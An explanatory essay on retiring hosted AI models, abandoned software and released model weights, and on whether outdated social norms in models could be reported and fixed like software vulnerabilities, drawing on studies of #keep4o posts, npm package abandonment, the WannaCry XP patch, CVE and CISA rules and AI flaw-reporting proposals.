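OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The programmer and blogger Willison noted at the time that there was no deprecation period. After protests, OpenAI brought the model back for paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users about two weeks' notice.

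OpenAI said that by then 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users.

Some of the people who objected used the hashtag #keep4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 original posts with that hashtag, posted on the social network X from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40 per cent of the usable posts gave an explicit reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes to it. Of those, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with the model, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could give up to two reasons.

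Among the posts in Wu's study that made a specific demand, 42 per cent called for access to GPT-4o to be restored or maintained, and 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. About 21 per cent objected to changes in the model's behaviour while it was still available. In September 2025, for instance, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to a different model during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

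The people who used the hashtag wanted to keep GPT-4o, so the study cannot show how ChatGPT users in general felt. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each, and Wu's checks on the classification are still preliminary. The study is good evidence of what a committed minority valued, much of which would not appear in a comparison of test scores. Wu concludes that a model's technical successor does not necessarily replace it effectively for the people who used it.

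Researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a model that has been retired. Wolfrath and colleagues found 8,931 mentions of specific language models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. For 42 per cent of these mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it. The overall share has since risen, because the researchers counted GPT-4o, with about 1,300 mentions, as having no end date, which is no longer true.

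Retirement also makes normative staleness harder to study. Someone who wants to know how advice on workplace messages has changed since 2024 needs to question a model from 2024. Saved answers help only if someone asked the right questions while the model was still available.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the interests of researchers and of users attached to particular models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. The commitment does not include access to the models, and preserved weights are of little use to customers who can't run them. Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

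Anthropic has made one exception so far, for Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying subscribers can still use the model in the company's chat app and that developers can apply for access. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and has not promised to do the same for other models. An old model that stays available keeps its old norms. A researcher may want those norms, but someone asking for everyday advice may not notice how old the advice is.

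### Why replacement is not repair

Retirement limits how out of date a hosted model's norms can become. The longest-serving model in the table will have been in service for 29 months, compared with fifteen years of support for Ubuntu 14.04. If providers keep to their current schedules, few people in the 2030s will be getting advice from a hosted model released in 2026.

Anthropic retires models to free capacity, so the timing has little to do with norms. A model may be retired next month even if its norms still suit its users, or stay in service for another year even if its advice on one subject is badly out of date.

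Users also get all of a successor model's norms at once. Suppose the manager who asked about the ten o'clock message uses a writing assistant whose provider moves to a newer model. The new model advises waiting until morning, which is what the staff would want. It may also word condolence letters more formally, reject a joke that the old model would have allowed, and use a different name for a group of people. The manager did not choose these changes and will not receive a list of them. The provider probably has no complete list either, because the differences come from training and were not written one by one. In its release note for the February update to GPT-5.2 Instant, OpenAI said the update improved "response style and quality", which would not help anyone tell whether the advice on late messages had changed.

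A patch is a limited change to an existing version that removes a stated fault and leaves the rest unchanged. The OpenSSL developers, for example, could describe the Heartbleed fix as a check on the length of a message. Replacing a model is not a patch, even if it removes an outdated norm, because the provider withdraws the existing version, may change the answer to almost any question, and doesn't need to have identified a fault.

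Fortune reports that OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.2 that discourage the kind of social relationships some people had formed with GPT-4o. This changed the norm for how a chatbot should treat someone who turns to it for company. Many #keep4o users called the change a loss, though many people would call it a correction. Because it came as part of a new model, users could not accept or decline it separately from the model's other changes.

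Replacing a hosted model is more like a compulsory software upgrade, such as the move from Windows 10 to Windows 11, than a security update, because many things change at once. However, a Windows 10 user can put off the move and accept the risk, while the user of a retired model can no longer run it.

Changing norms together can also help, because a newly trained model may handle related questions, such as those about late messages and weekend calls, more consistently than an old one with one answer changed. But the developer still chose its training data and rules, so the new norms may not suit a particular office.

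Customers can make their own list of differences between the old model and the new one. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests on both before switching. A company could ask each model several hundred questions about conduct at work, read the answers that differ, and use the system prompt to change some of those it dislikes. It would have to collect the old model's answers before the retirement date.

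## Abandoned software and released model weights

A software library or a file of model weights that people have copied can stay in use long after its makers stop working on it, unlike a retired hosted model.

Abandoned software is software still in use that nobody maintains, whether or not anyone announced an end date. An end-of-support date ends only one supplier's promise, and someone else may keep fixing the program. Users may also know the date years ahead, as Windows 10 users did. Many open-source libraries have no support period, and their maintainers, often volunteers, may stop without telling anyone.

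It is hard to tell when a software project was abandoned. Miller, He and colleagues note in *Designing Abandabot* that researchers have no agreed rule for when inactivity becomes abandonment. A small library that does its job correctly may need no changes for years, and from the outside it looks much like one whose author has left.

### How open-source projects lose their maintainers

Many open-source projects depend on one or two people. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,932 GitHub projects, chosen from the 500 most popular in each of six programming languages because they had enough history to analyse. It estimates each project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. It was one for 57 per cent of the projects and two for another 25 per cent.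 The paper gives OpenSSL, the library with the Heartbleed fault, as an example. Two-thirds of web servers used it, and a single developer maintained it until 2014.

The researchers counted core developers as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By that rule, 315 projects (16 per cent) lost all their core developers, usually within the first two years of development. New core developers took over 128 of the 315, and in most of those cases one newcomer was enough. The 33 surveyed people who had taken over a project did so mainly because they used the software themselves. Their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the original code.

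Some of these departures were only long breaks. When the researchers tested the one-year rule, it would have counted 18 per cent of core developers who later came back as having left. *Myth* (2024), a paper that disputes how critical the loss of core developers is, cites a study of 18 projects in which those who left had a 35 to 55 per cent chance of returning. But Avelino's team excluded projects whose owners had labelled them unmaintained, which would make 16 per cent an underestimate.

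### Why users may not notice

A software package, a bundle of code that other programs install and use, keeps doing the same thing after its maintainers abandon it. In *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023) interviewed 33 developers whose projects relied on abandoned packages. Some developers learned of the abandonment when they tried to move to a newer version of a programming language and the package would not run on it. Others noticed unanswered bug reports or came across a notice while looking for something else. Several saw no meaningful effect on their project. None reported a security flaw from an abandoned package, although they could only report flaws they knew about.

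Checking for updates can fail to show that a package has been abandoned. A common measure of risk, version lag, compares the installed version of a package with the newest one. If the author has stopped releasing versions, a copy of the last release has a lag of zero. *MALTA* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) examined 11,047 Debian packages and added signs of activity, such as recent commits and replies to proposed changes. This moved 62.2 per cent of the packages that version lag had rated low risk into the high-risk group. On average, nobody had committed a change to those packages for about five and a half years, but the owners of only 9.8 per cent had archived them. Some may be finished rather than abandoned. The method estimates the likelihood of maintenance and cannot confirm that anyone has left.

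Open-weight models have the same problem. An update check will correctly show that the last model in a family is the latest version, even after the developer has discontinued the family.

Developers often do nothing even when a package is clearly abandoned. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues studied 28,100 widely used packages on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, from 2015 to 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers announced that it was, or if it had no activity for two years after at least two years of regular activity. By this deliberately strict test, 4,108 packages (15 per cent) became abandoned. The researchers estimate that about 78,000 still-active GitHub projects relied directly on one of them.

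They then followed samples of such projects until September 2023 and compared the projects' responses to abandonment with their responses to ordinary updates and security patches.

| Event in a package | Projects that responded | Average delay among those that did |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers abandoned it | 18% | 13.5 months |
| Maintainers released an ordinary update | 17% | 10.5 months |
| Maintainers released a security patch | 44% | 8.5 months |

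These figures exclude projects that install updates automatically. Automatic installation would have handled many of the updates and most of the security patches, but it cannot replace abandoned software, because someone has to choose the replacement.

Doing nothing about an abandoned package or model is sometimes reasonable. The 22 maintainers interviewed for *Designing Abandabot* considered how important the package's function was, how deeply they had built it into their project, whether alternatives existed, and whether outside changes would force them to act. Changing norms are one such outside change, and they put little pressure on the owner of a model that sorts invoices but much more on the owner of one that helps managers write to staff.

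### Remedies for abandoned software

A new maintainer who takes over the original project is usually the easiest remedy for users, because fixes then arrive from the source their programs already use. But a dishonest maintainer can send harmful code through that same source. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, unknowingly handed it to a malicious developer, who added code to steal cryptocurrency (*An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges*, 2024). The paper recommends relying on organisations of volunteers who jointly maintain abandoned packages.

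If nobody can reach the owner of an open-source project, other developers can fork it, which means copying the code and developing the copy separately. The licence lets them do this without asking the owner, but users have to find the fork and switch to it. Users can also pay a third party for fixes, as Ubuntu Pro subscribers do for packages that Canonical did not write.

A departing maintainer can at least leave a notice. GitHub lets owners archive a project, which makes it read-only and displays a banner, and npm can warn anyone who installs a deprecated package. In the npm study, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package at any given time if its maintainers had announced the abandonment (95 per cent confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). Packages with notices may have differed in other ways, but a notice takes almost no effort to write.

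### The Windows XP patch during the WannaCry attack

Suppliers occasionally fix software after support has ended. On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, hit organisations around the world, including England's National Health Service. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March for supported versions of Windows. Support for most Windows XP computers had ended in 2014, according to Engadget's *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight 'WannaCrypt' attacks* (2017). By 2017, Microsoft supplied fixes for XP only to particular customers under a separate arrangement called custom support.

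On the day of the WannaCrypt attack, Microsoft released the fix for XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003 to everyone. In *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017), Phillip Misner of the company's security centre called this a "highly unusual step", and said the reasons were the potential impact on customers and the principle of "protecting our customer ecosystem overall".

The second reason matters because WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. BetaNews' *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight the WannaCrypt ransomware attacks* reported that it was spreading by targeting out-of-date systems. The owner of an old computer might have accepted the risk of running it without support, but an infection could spread to the machines of people who had not agreed to that risk. Suppliers can defend an end-of-support date by pointing out that users had years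 of warning and chose to stay, but this does not address the harm to those other people.

The patch protected only those XP machines whose owners heard about it, downloaded it and installed it. Supported machines were also exposed if nobody had installed the March update, so continued support alone would not have been enough. Microsoft fixed one flaw and did not resume general support for XP. If suppliers often patched unsupported software, customers would have less reason to upgrade.

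Microsoft could act within a day because it still had the code and engineers who knew it. Most abandoned libraries have no such company behind them.

### Who could maintain released weights

Anyone with a suitable licence and enough computing power can train an open-weight model further, but taking one over is harder than taking over a software library. A library's new maintainer can read its source code, whereas the closest equivalent for a model is its training data and the program that processed it, neither of which is contained in the weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Someone who took over a model without disclosed data would have to correct its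 norms without seeing the text it had learned them from.

Dishonest adopters would also be harder to catch. A programmer could find the theft code in event-stream by reading it, but nobody could read a file of weights and see that a new maintainer had changed the model's advice on hiring.

In 2024, the company Runway took down its download page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Copies already on people's computers kept working, but Nair, a developer, warned that some programs would fail if they needed to fetch files from the missing page. Other people soon adopted the model by uploading copies. The best-known copy belongs to a Hugging Face group with one listed member, who describes the group's contents as "Legacy deprecated" models. The group has kept the model available without maintaining it, and the listing shows 2.36 million downloads and no update since September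 2024.

A fine-tuned descendant looks more like a fork, because someone has copied the weights and changed them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 146 derivatives of one IBM language model alone. But a maintained fork also continues the original's work and keeps repairing its faults. A developer who fine-tunes a model to summarise medical notes has a different aim and may never test its advice about late messages. Users of the original could not simply switch to that descendant. It would count as a maintained fork only if its developer set out to serve those users and kept correcting the model for them.

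It is hard to tell from activity records which descendants meet that test. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71 per cent of models had fewer than five commits, while some of those with the most commits had them because software saved the model automatically during training. Upload dates can also mislead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives despite few recent releases, so a descendant uploaded this month may have a base model whose pretraining text ended years ago.

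Paid maintenance is more plausible. Longpre's team describe a growing group of developers who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. A company could hire one of them to test a model's advice every year and retrain it if necessary. Like an LTS promise, the contract would have to state whose norms to follow. The corrections would reach only the copies that the contractor's customers used.

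### Publishers who changed or withdrew released weights

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed the required toxicity testing. Several people who had already downloaded it then uploaded it again. 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet. After the withdrawal, OctoAI, which hosted a copy, ran its own toxicity tests and published them in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*.

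Stability AI changed Stable Diffusion's behaviour by releasing new versions. For version 2.0 it removed nude and other sexual images from the training data on moral and legal grounds, chiefly to prevent people from generating images of child abuse. Part of the community objected, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. The company then partly reversed course. It made version 2.1 by training version 2 further, partly with a much looser setting of the filter for unsafe images, as Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* records. People who disliked the removal could keep using version 1.5, but GPT-4o users had no such option when OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT.

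An emergency fix for released weights would be less certain to reach people than the XP patch was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. XP owners also had to install the patch themselves, but it left their other programs in place. Corrected weights would replace the whole model, and anyone who had fine-tuned the old weights would have to do it again.

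The makers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, plan to send corrections after release without changing the weights. In their use policy, quoted in the forum thread *Apertus*, they promise a regularly updated file that filters the model's output based on requests from people who want their personal data removed. They advise users to download the file every six months, but as of June 2026 they had not yet provided it, according to *Apertus why fully open matters more* (2026).

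Such a filter would work better for names than for norms. The file is to contain hashes, short codes calculated from pieces of text, so that a program can recognise a listed item and remove it. A person's name has only a few spellings, while advice that a late message is fine can be worded in many ways. Even if the filter removed that advice, the manager would still lack better advice.

### Notices and end dates on model cards

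A model card is the page that describes a model's purpose, training and limits. A publisher could put an end date on it, and some people who re-upload old models already add warnings. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, ZXC172's page for a re-uploaded copy of that model, says that the model dates from 2022 and is several generations behind.

An end date for released weights would need a clear meaning, because most publishers promise no fixes and "supported until 2029" would often be false. A publisher could instead state the cutoff date of the pretraining text, when the model was later trained to behave well, and a date after which it no longer recommends the model for advice about people. The last date would be a judgement, like a best-before date on food.

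Many users would never see a warning on a model's card. A program can load a model without displaying its card, and someone typing into a chat window may not know which model is answering. Hugging Face could show a warning on download, as npm does on installation, but this would not reach people who already had a copy. Lambert and Brand point out that a large organisation may download a model once and then run it internally for as long as it likes.

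Users of a model are also harder to contact directly than users of a library. The abandoned npm packages each had an average of 19 active projects depending directly on them, few enough for a departing maintainer to contact them all. Liip's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* reports more than four million downloads of Apertus, but the model's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but the publisher still has no list of those users.

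### Whether outdated norms harm other people

Microsoft patched XP partly because unpatched machines endangered others. A similar argument applies to models that advise people on how to treat someone else. The staff who receive messages at ten at night did not choose their manager's writing assistant and cannot update it. Copies of the same model also tend to give similar advice, so it may push thousands of managers in the same direction on late messages, or on how to regard a job applicant who took years off to care for a parent, while a single colleague with old-fashioned views could not influence that many people. The people affected may never learn that a model played a part.

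The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. The report's examples are technical, such as vulnerability to attack, but a model built on it can inherit outdated norms in the same way if its developer never tests for them.

The comparison with WannaCry fails in an important way, however, because an outdated model does not alter other models. A computer infected with WannaCry could infect others, so each infection increased the danger to machines whose owners had done nothing. Even a model derived from an outdated one inherits its norms only because a developer chose to build on it. The harm from an outdated model grows with the number of people who use it and act on its advice, and stops growing when they stop using it.

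People can also disagree with what they read. A manager who thinks ten o'clock is too late can ignore the suggestion, while a vulnerable computer could not block the worm. If the manager does send the message, the staff can complain to someone responsible for it, though some may not want to because they prefer to clear their messages in the evening.

The protection that disagreement gives depends on how people use the model. New managers may ask about late messages because they do not know what is normal, so they have no opinion to compare with the answer. Nobody has a chance to object beforehand when an assistant writes and sends messages by itself, or when a system rejects job applications before a person has read them.

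The argument from harm to others therefore supports some duty to deal with outdated norms, but not as urgently as Microsoft had to patch XP, when an infection was spreading by the hour. Outdated advice does harm through many separate decisions, which leaves time to test a model, warn its users or replace it. For open weights, most of that work would fall to the organisations that deploy them, because they control the copies in use and know whom the answers affect.

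## Vulnerability reports, and whether an outdated norm can be reported as one

A supplier can only fix a fault that somebody has noticed and reported. Over about thirty years, the software industry has developed a routine for reporting and handling vulnerabilities, with catalogue numbers, severity scores and deadlines. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security property the software should have, such as keeping passwords secret.

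A user whose model gives outdated advice has also found something wrong and could report it to the provider. How much of the security routine would work for such a report depends on what each step requires.

### From discovery to installation

A researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the supplier privately, because a public description would also help attackers. The supplier tries to reproduce the flaw by following the researcher's steps on the same version, and prepares a fix if that works. Researchers commonly wait 90 days before they publish. Practitioners call this process coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) mentions a 2023 case in which researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after the 90 days.

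A confirmed vulnerability normally gets a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, manages the catalogue and authorises other organisations to issue numbers within their own areas. MITRE also settles disputes, for instance when a researcher and an open-source foundation disagree about whether a report describes a real vulnerability.

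The US National Vulnerability Database then adds the standard name of the affected product, the type of weakness and a severity score from 0 to 10. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines the answers to fixed questions, including how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and whether they can then read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or stop the system working (availability). An organisation can use the product name to check whether it runs the affected software, and the score to help decide what to fix first.

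The last step is installing the fix, which is often slow, as it was before the WannaCry attack. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, so anyone who has not installed it is in more danger than before.

### Deadlines for fixing and reporting

Some organisations therefore have to install fixes by a deadline. On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued new rules for federal civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of each fix on four questions:

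- Can the public reach the affected system, for example over the internet?
- Is the vulnerability in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give the attacker partial or total control of the system?

Each question has two possible answers, which makes sixteen combinations. Depending on the combination, an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to install the fix, and the least risky flaws can wait until the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. In some cases the agency must also check whether an attacker got in before the fix was installed. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

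The directive lets agencies spend less effort on minor flaws so that they can deal with dangerous ones faster. CISA wants them to move faster because attackers exploit unpatched flaws and their use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also set deadlines for manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

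Addleshaw Goddard explain that this duty continues after the product's support period ends, although the manufacturer no longer has to fix what it reports. The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of the problem, whether from its own engineers, a customer's complaint or a news story.

### Faults as departures from a specification

These deadlines work only if suppliers and researchers can usually agree on whether a fault exists. They could agree about Heartbleed because the published standard for the feature required a computer to discard any message whose stated length was too large. OpenSSL replied to such messages, so anyone who compared its behaviour with the standard could see that it was wrong.

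*Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) considers how a document gets this kind of authority over a program. Its example is the definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers as the largest number that divides both. The definition becomes a specification when someone decides that a program must obey it. If the program then gives 4 for 12 and 18 instead of 6, the programmer changes the program.

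Turner then imagines someone who finds the same program on a scrap of paper, runs it a few times and guesses that it calculates greatest common divisors. The sentence is now a theory about the program. If the program gives 4, the theory was wrong, and the person changes it. The wording is the same in both cases, but they differ in whether people revise the program or the sentence when the two disagree. In an earlier paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Turner wrote that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact".

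In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) reach a similar view by asking how software can go wrong. They say an object dysfunctions when it fails to do its job, and misfunctions when it does its job but has an unwanted side effect. They argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because every copy follows the same design. If a programmer meant to multiply two numbers but wrote code that adds them, every copy will add correctly. The mistake is in the design, and people can see it only by comparing the code with what the programmer intended.

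De Haas and Houkes (2025) object in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that the argument assumes engineers completely control what a machine does, whereas modern software is too complex for anyone to find every fault and depends on many other people's work when it runs. Their objection is stronger for a language model, whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line. But the objection concerns who or what is to blame for a fault, and people would still need a standard to recognise one.

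The idea of misfunction fits outdated norms better. For Floridi and colleagues, a type of product misfunctions if using it typically has a side effect that is a reason not to use it, and a comparable product could do the same job without that effect. In their example, people regarded exhaust fumes as regrettable but normal while every practical car polluted. As clean cars become available at a similar cost, people may come to see the same fumes as a misfunction, even though the older cars have not changed.

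By this reasoning, an old model's outdated wording could become a misfunction once comparable models did the same work without it. However, Floridi and colleagues compare products using a shared description of what such products are meant to do, so someone would still have to decide that using current terms is part of a writing assistant's job.

### Flaw reports for AI models

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, damaging confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell and colleagues point out that many reports of bias in AI systems do not meet this definition. They propose a broader category, the flaw, for unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer would state in the model card. For example, if a developer stated there that an image generator's pictures are free of demographic bias, a reporter could submit pictures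 that show such bias.

Under this proposal, the same output may be a flaw in one model and not in another. Meta published an extensive model card for Llama 2. Mistral published a sparse one for a base model that it expected other developers to build on, which left little to report flaws against.

A single bad answer is also weak evidence. People expect a spam filter to miss some emails, so its developer learns very little from a report of one missed email. A reporter needs enough examples to show a pattern, and must not pick only the worst. The developer would first check that the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour contradicts the model card. If it rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data. The organisers of a public test at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference tried this process with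 model cards, statistical evidence and a panel to settle disputes.

Later work has widened the definition. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as anything that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition draws partly on a 2025 paper that Longpre also led. Because it includes implicit policies, a user could report an outdated norm that no document mentions, but the developer could reply that it never had such a policy.

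*FLARE-AI* compared twelve existing systems for reporting AI problems. Their forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI had one form for security vulnerabilities and another for objectionable content, while Google's security programme sent content violations to separate channels. The paper concluded that AI flaw reporting is decades behind software flaw reporting.

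Their own system, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and can send one report to several organisations. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. They can answer no to all three and continue, so the form would accept a complaint about outdated wording. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE and Hugging Face were among the organisations that helped develop the system, and several of those involved have committed to receiving reports through it. The researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior".

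### Published behaviour documents as specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. For someone reporting a flaw in a model, they are the closest thing to the standard that OpenSSL violated. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that publishing the company's intentions lets outsiders judge whether a model's behavior is a mistake or deliberate.

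Turner's test is whether people change the document or the model when the two disagree. OpenAI says that if training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the model's behaviour or the Spec. The Spec works as a specification when OpenAI adjusts the model, but is closer to what Turner calls a theory when OpenAI adjusts the Spec to match the model. Turner accepts that people sometimes revise genuine specifications, for instance because they misstated what the client wanted. But someone who reports an outdated norm cannot know in advance whether OpenAI will change the Spec or the model.

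Anthropic gives *Claude's Constitution* (2026) a stronger position, calling it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. The company promises to be open about such departures, for example in the system cards it publishes with its models. The Decoder notes that the constitution does not fully cover some models for specialised uses.

Both companies revise these documents, so a reporter also has to choose a version. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. In August 2026 it removed guidance for older models and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A model from 2024 might therefore comply with the Spec of its own year and break the current one. The older version is the fairer test of whether OpenAI kept its promises, but the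 current version is more useful to someone deciding whether to keep using the model. Even the current version may lag behind public opinion.

Most of the rules are also too general to settle a dispute about a particular word. A clause about suitable style does not list the terms a considerate writer avoids. Many of the Spec's rules are defaults, which businesses using a model can override. For example, a museum could legitimately ask for the language of 1950 in an exhibition about that year.

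### A report on an outdated term

In October 2010, President Obama signed Rosa's Law, which replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in several US federal health, education and labour laws. It is named after Rosa Marcellino, a girl with Down's syndrome whose family campaigned for the change. The older term had been the standard clinical one, but people had long used it as an insult.

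Suppose a teacher in the United States asks a model in 2026 for a letter to parents, the model writes that the school supports pupils with "mental retardation", and the teacher decides to report it. The table combines fields from Cattell and colleagues' template, FLARE-AI, CVE entries and CISA's directive. The test results are invented.

| Field | The teacher's entry | Can it be filled in? |
|---|---|---|
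| System and version | The provider, the model's dated name and the app used | Yes |
| Description | Uses "mental retardation" as the current term in a new letter | Yes |
| Samples | 100 requests for similar letters, of which 34 produced the term | Yes |
| One-off or systematic | Systematic | Yes |
| Rule broken | A clause in the provider's behaviour document, if one applies | Partly |
| Date it became wrong | 5 October 2010 in the federal laws concerned | Partly |
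| Severity | 0 under CVSS | Not usefully |
| Affected users | Pupils with intellectual disabilities and their families, number unknown | No |
| Proof of exploitation | None | No |
| Deadline | None | No |

The first four fields are straightforward, as they would be for a security flaw. The samples need some care, because the old term is sometimes correct. A model summarising *Atkins v. Virginia*, a 2002 Supreme Court decision, may need to quote the term because the judges used it. The teacher should therefore include some requests like this, to show that the fault lies in using the term as a current one.

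The model did not break Rosa's Law, which changed the wording of particular federal laws, did not compel states to change theirs, and placed no duty on the makers of writing software. The law is good evidence of a norm, but in Turner's terms nobody has given it jurisdiction over the model. A provider could do so with one sentence in its behaviour document, such as a rule that letters for US schools use the disability terms in current federal law. The teacher's report would then be almost as easy to check as a report of Heartbleed.

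The date is precise only for the law. The main US professional association in the field had dropped "mental retardation" from its name in 2007, and the American Psychiatric Association replaced the term in its diagnostic manual in 2013. A provider could reasonably defend any of these dates, but none shows when ordinary parents began to find the term offensive.

CVSS gives the letter a misleading severity score of 0, the same as for no vulnerability at all, because the letter lets nobody read or change data and does not stop the system working. Yet the letter might deeply hurt a parent. A provider could design a scale for that kind of harm, but people would disagree about the scores, and those who had never been called by the term might not be the best judges.

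The number of affected people is hard to find for a different reason. The provider of a hosted model could search its records for letters containing the term, if its privacy rules allowed it, but the people hurt are mostly the letters' readers, and the provider has no record of them. The developer of a downloaded open-weight model would not even have the letters.

### Measuring how far a model has fallen behind

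A single word backed by a law is an unusually clear case. To measure changes in attitudes, researchers can use surveys that have asked the public the same question for many years, such as the General Social Survey, which began in the United States in 1972. They give a model the question and its possible answers many times, then compare the distribution of the model's answers with that of the public's answers in each survey year.

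Imagine a survey in which office workers say whether a manager may message staff at ten at night. These figures are invented too.

| Source | Always | Sometimes | Never | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0 |
| Survey, 2020 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.05 |
| Survey, 2026 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.35 |

The distance is the average of two differences between the public and the model, first in the share who answered "always" and then in the share who answered either "always" or "sometimes". For 2026, the public's shares are 20 and 50 per cent and the model's are 55 and 85, so both differences are 35 points. A distance of 0 means that the two sets of answers have the same spread, and 1 means that the model and the public are at opposite ends of the scale.

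This model's answers are close to those of the public in 2020 and far from those of the public in 2026, as we would expect from normative staleness. The result still depends on the quality of the survey, whose respondents may differ from the model's users. The model's answers to a questionnaire also may not match what it writes for a manager.

OpenAI has published figures for a related gap, between its models' behaviour and its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several models with 596 prompts covering 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer, including its own, five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a median of 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent.

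Guo and Wolfe expect newer models to score somewhat higher because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. Part of the 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking may therefore be staleness, measured against a company's written norms rather than public opinion. The rest reflects real improvement. The published scores do not separate the two, but also testing each model against the Spec in force at its release would help. Many of the prompts also don't concern social norms. In one, the model has to reply with a single haiku even though the user asks for three.

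### Urgency without an attacker

The last two empty fields in the teacher's report, proof of exploitation and a deadline, are empty because both depend on what an attacker has done or could do. The table applies CISA's four questions to Heartbleed and to the outdated term.

| CISA's question | Heartbleed on a public web server | Outdated term in a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Can the public reach the system? | Yes | Yes |
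| Have attackers used the flaw? | Yes | No |
| Can they automate the attack? | Yes | There is no attack |
| How much control do they gain? | Partial | None |

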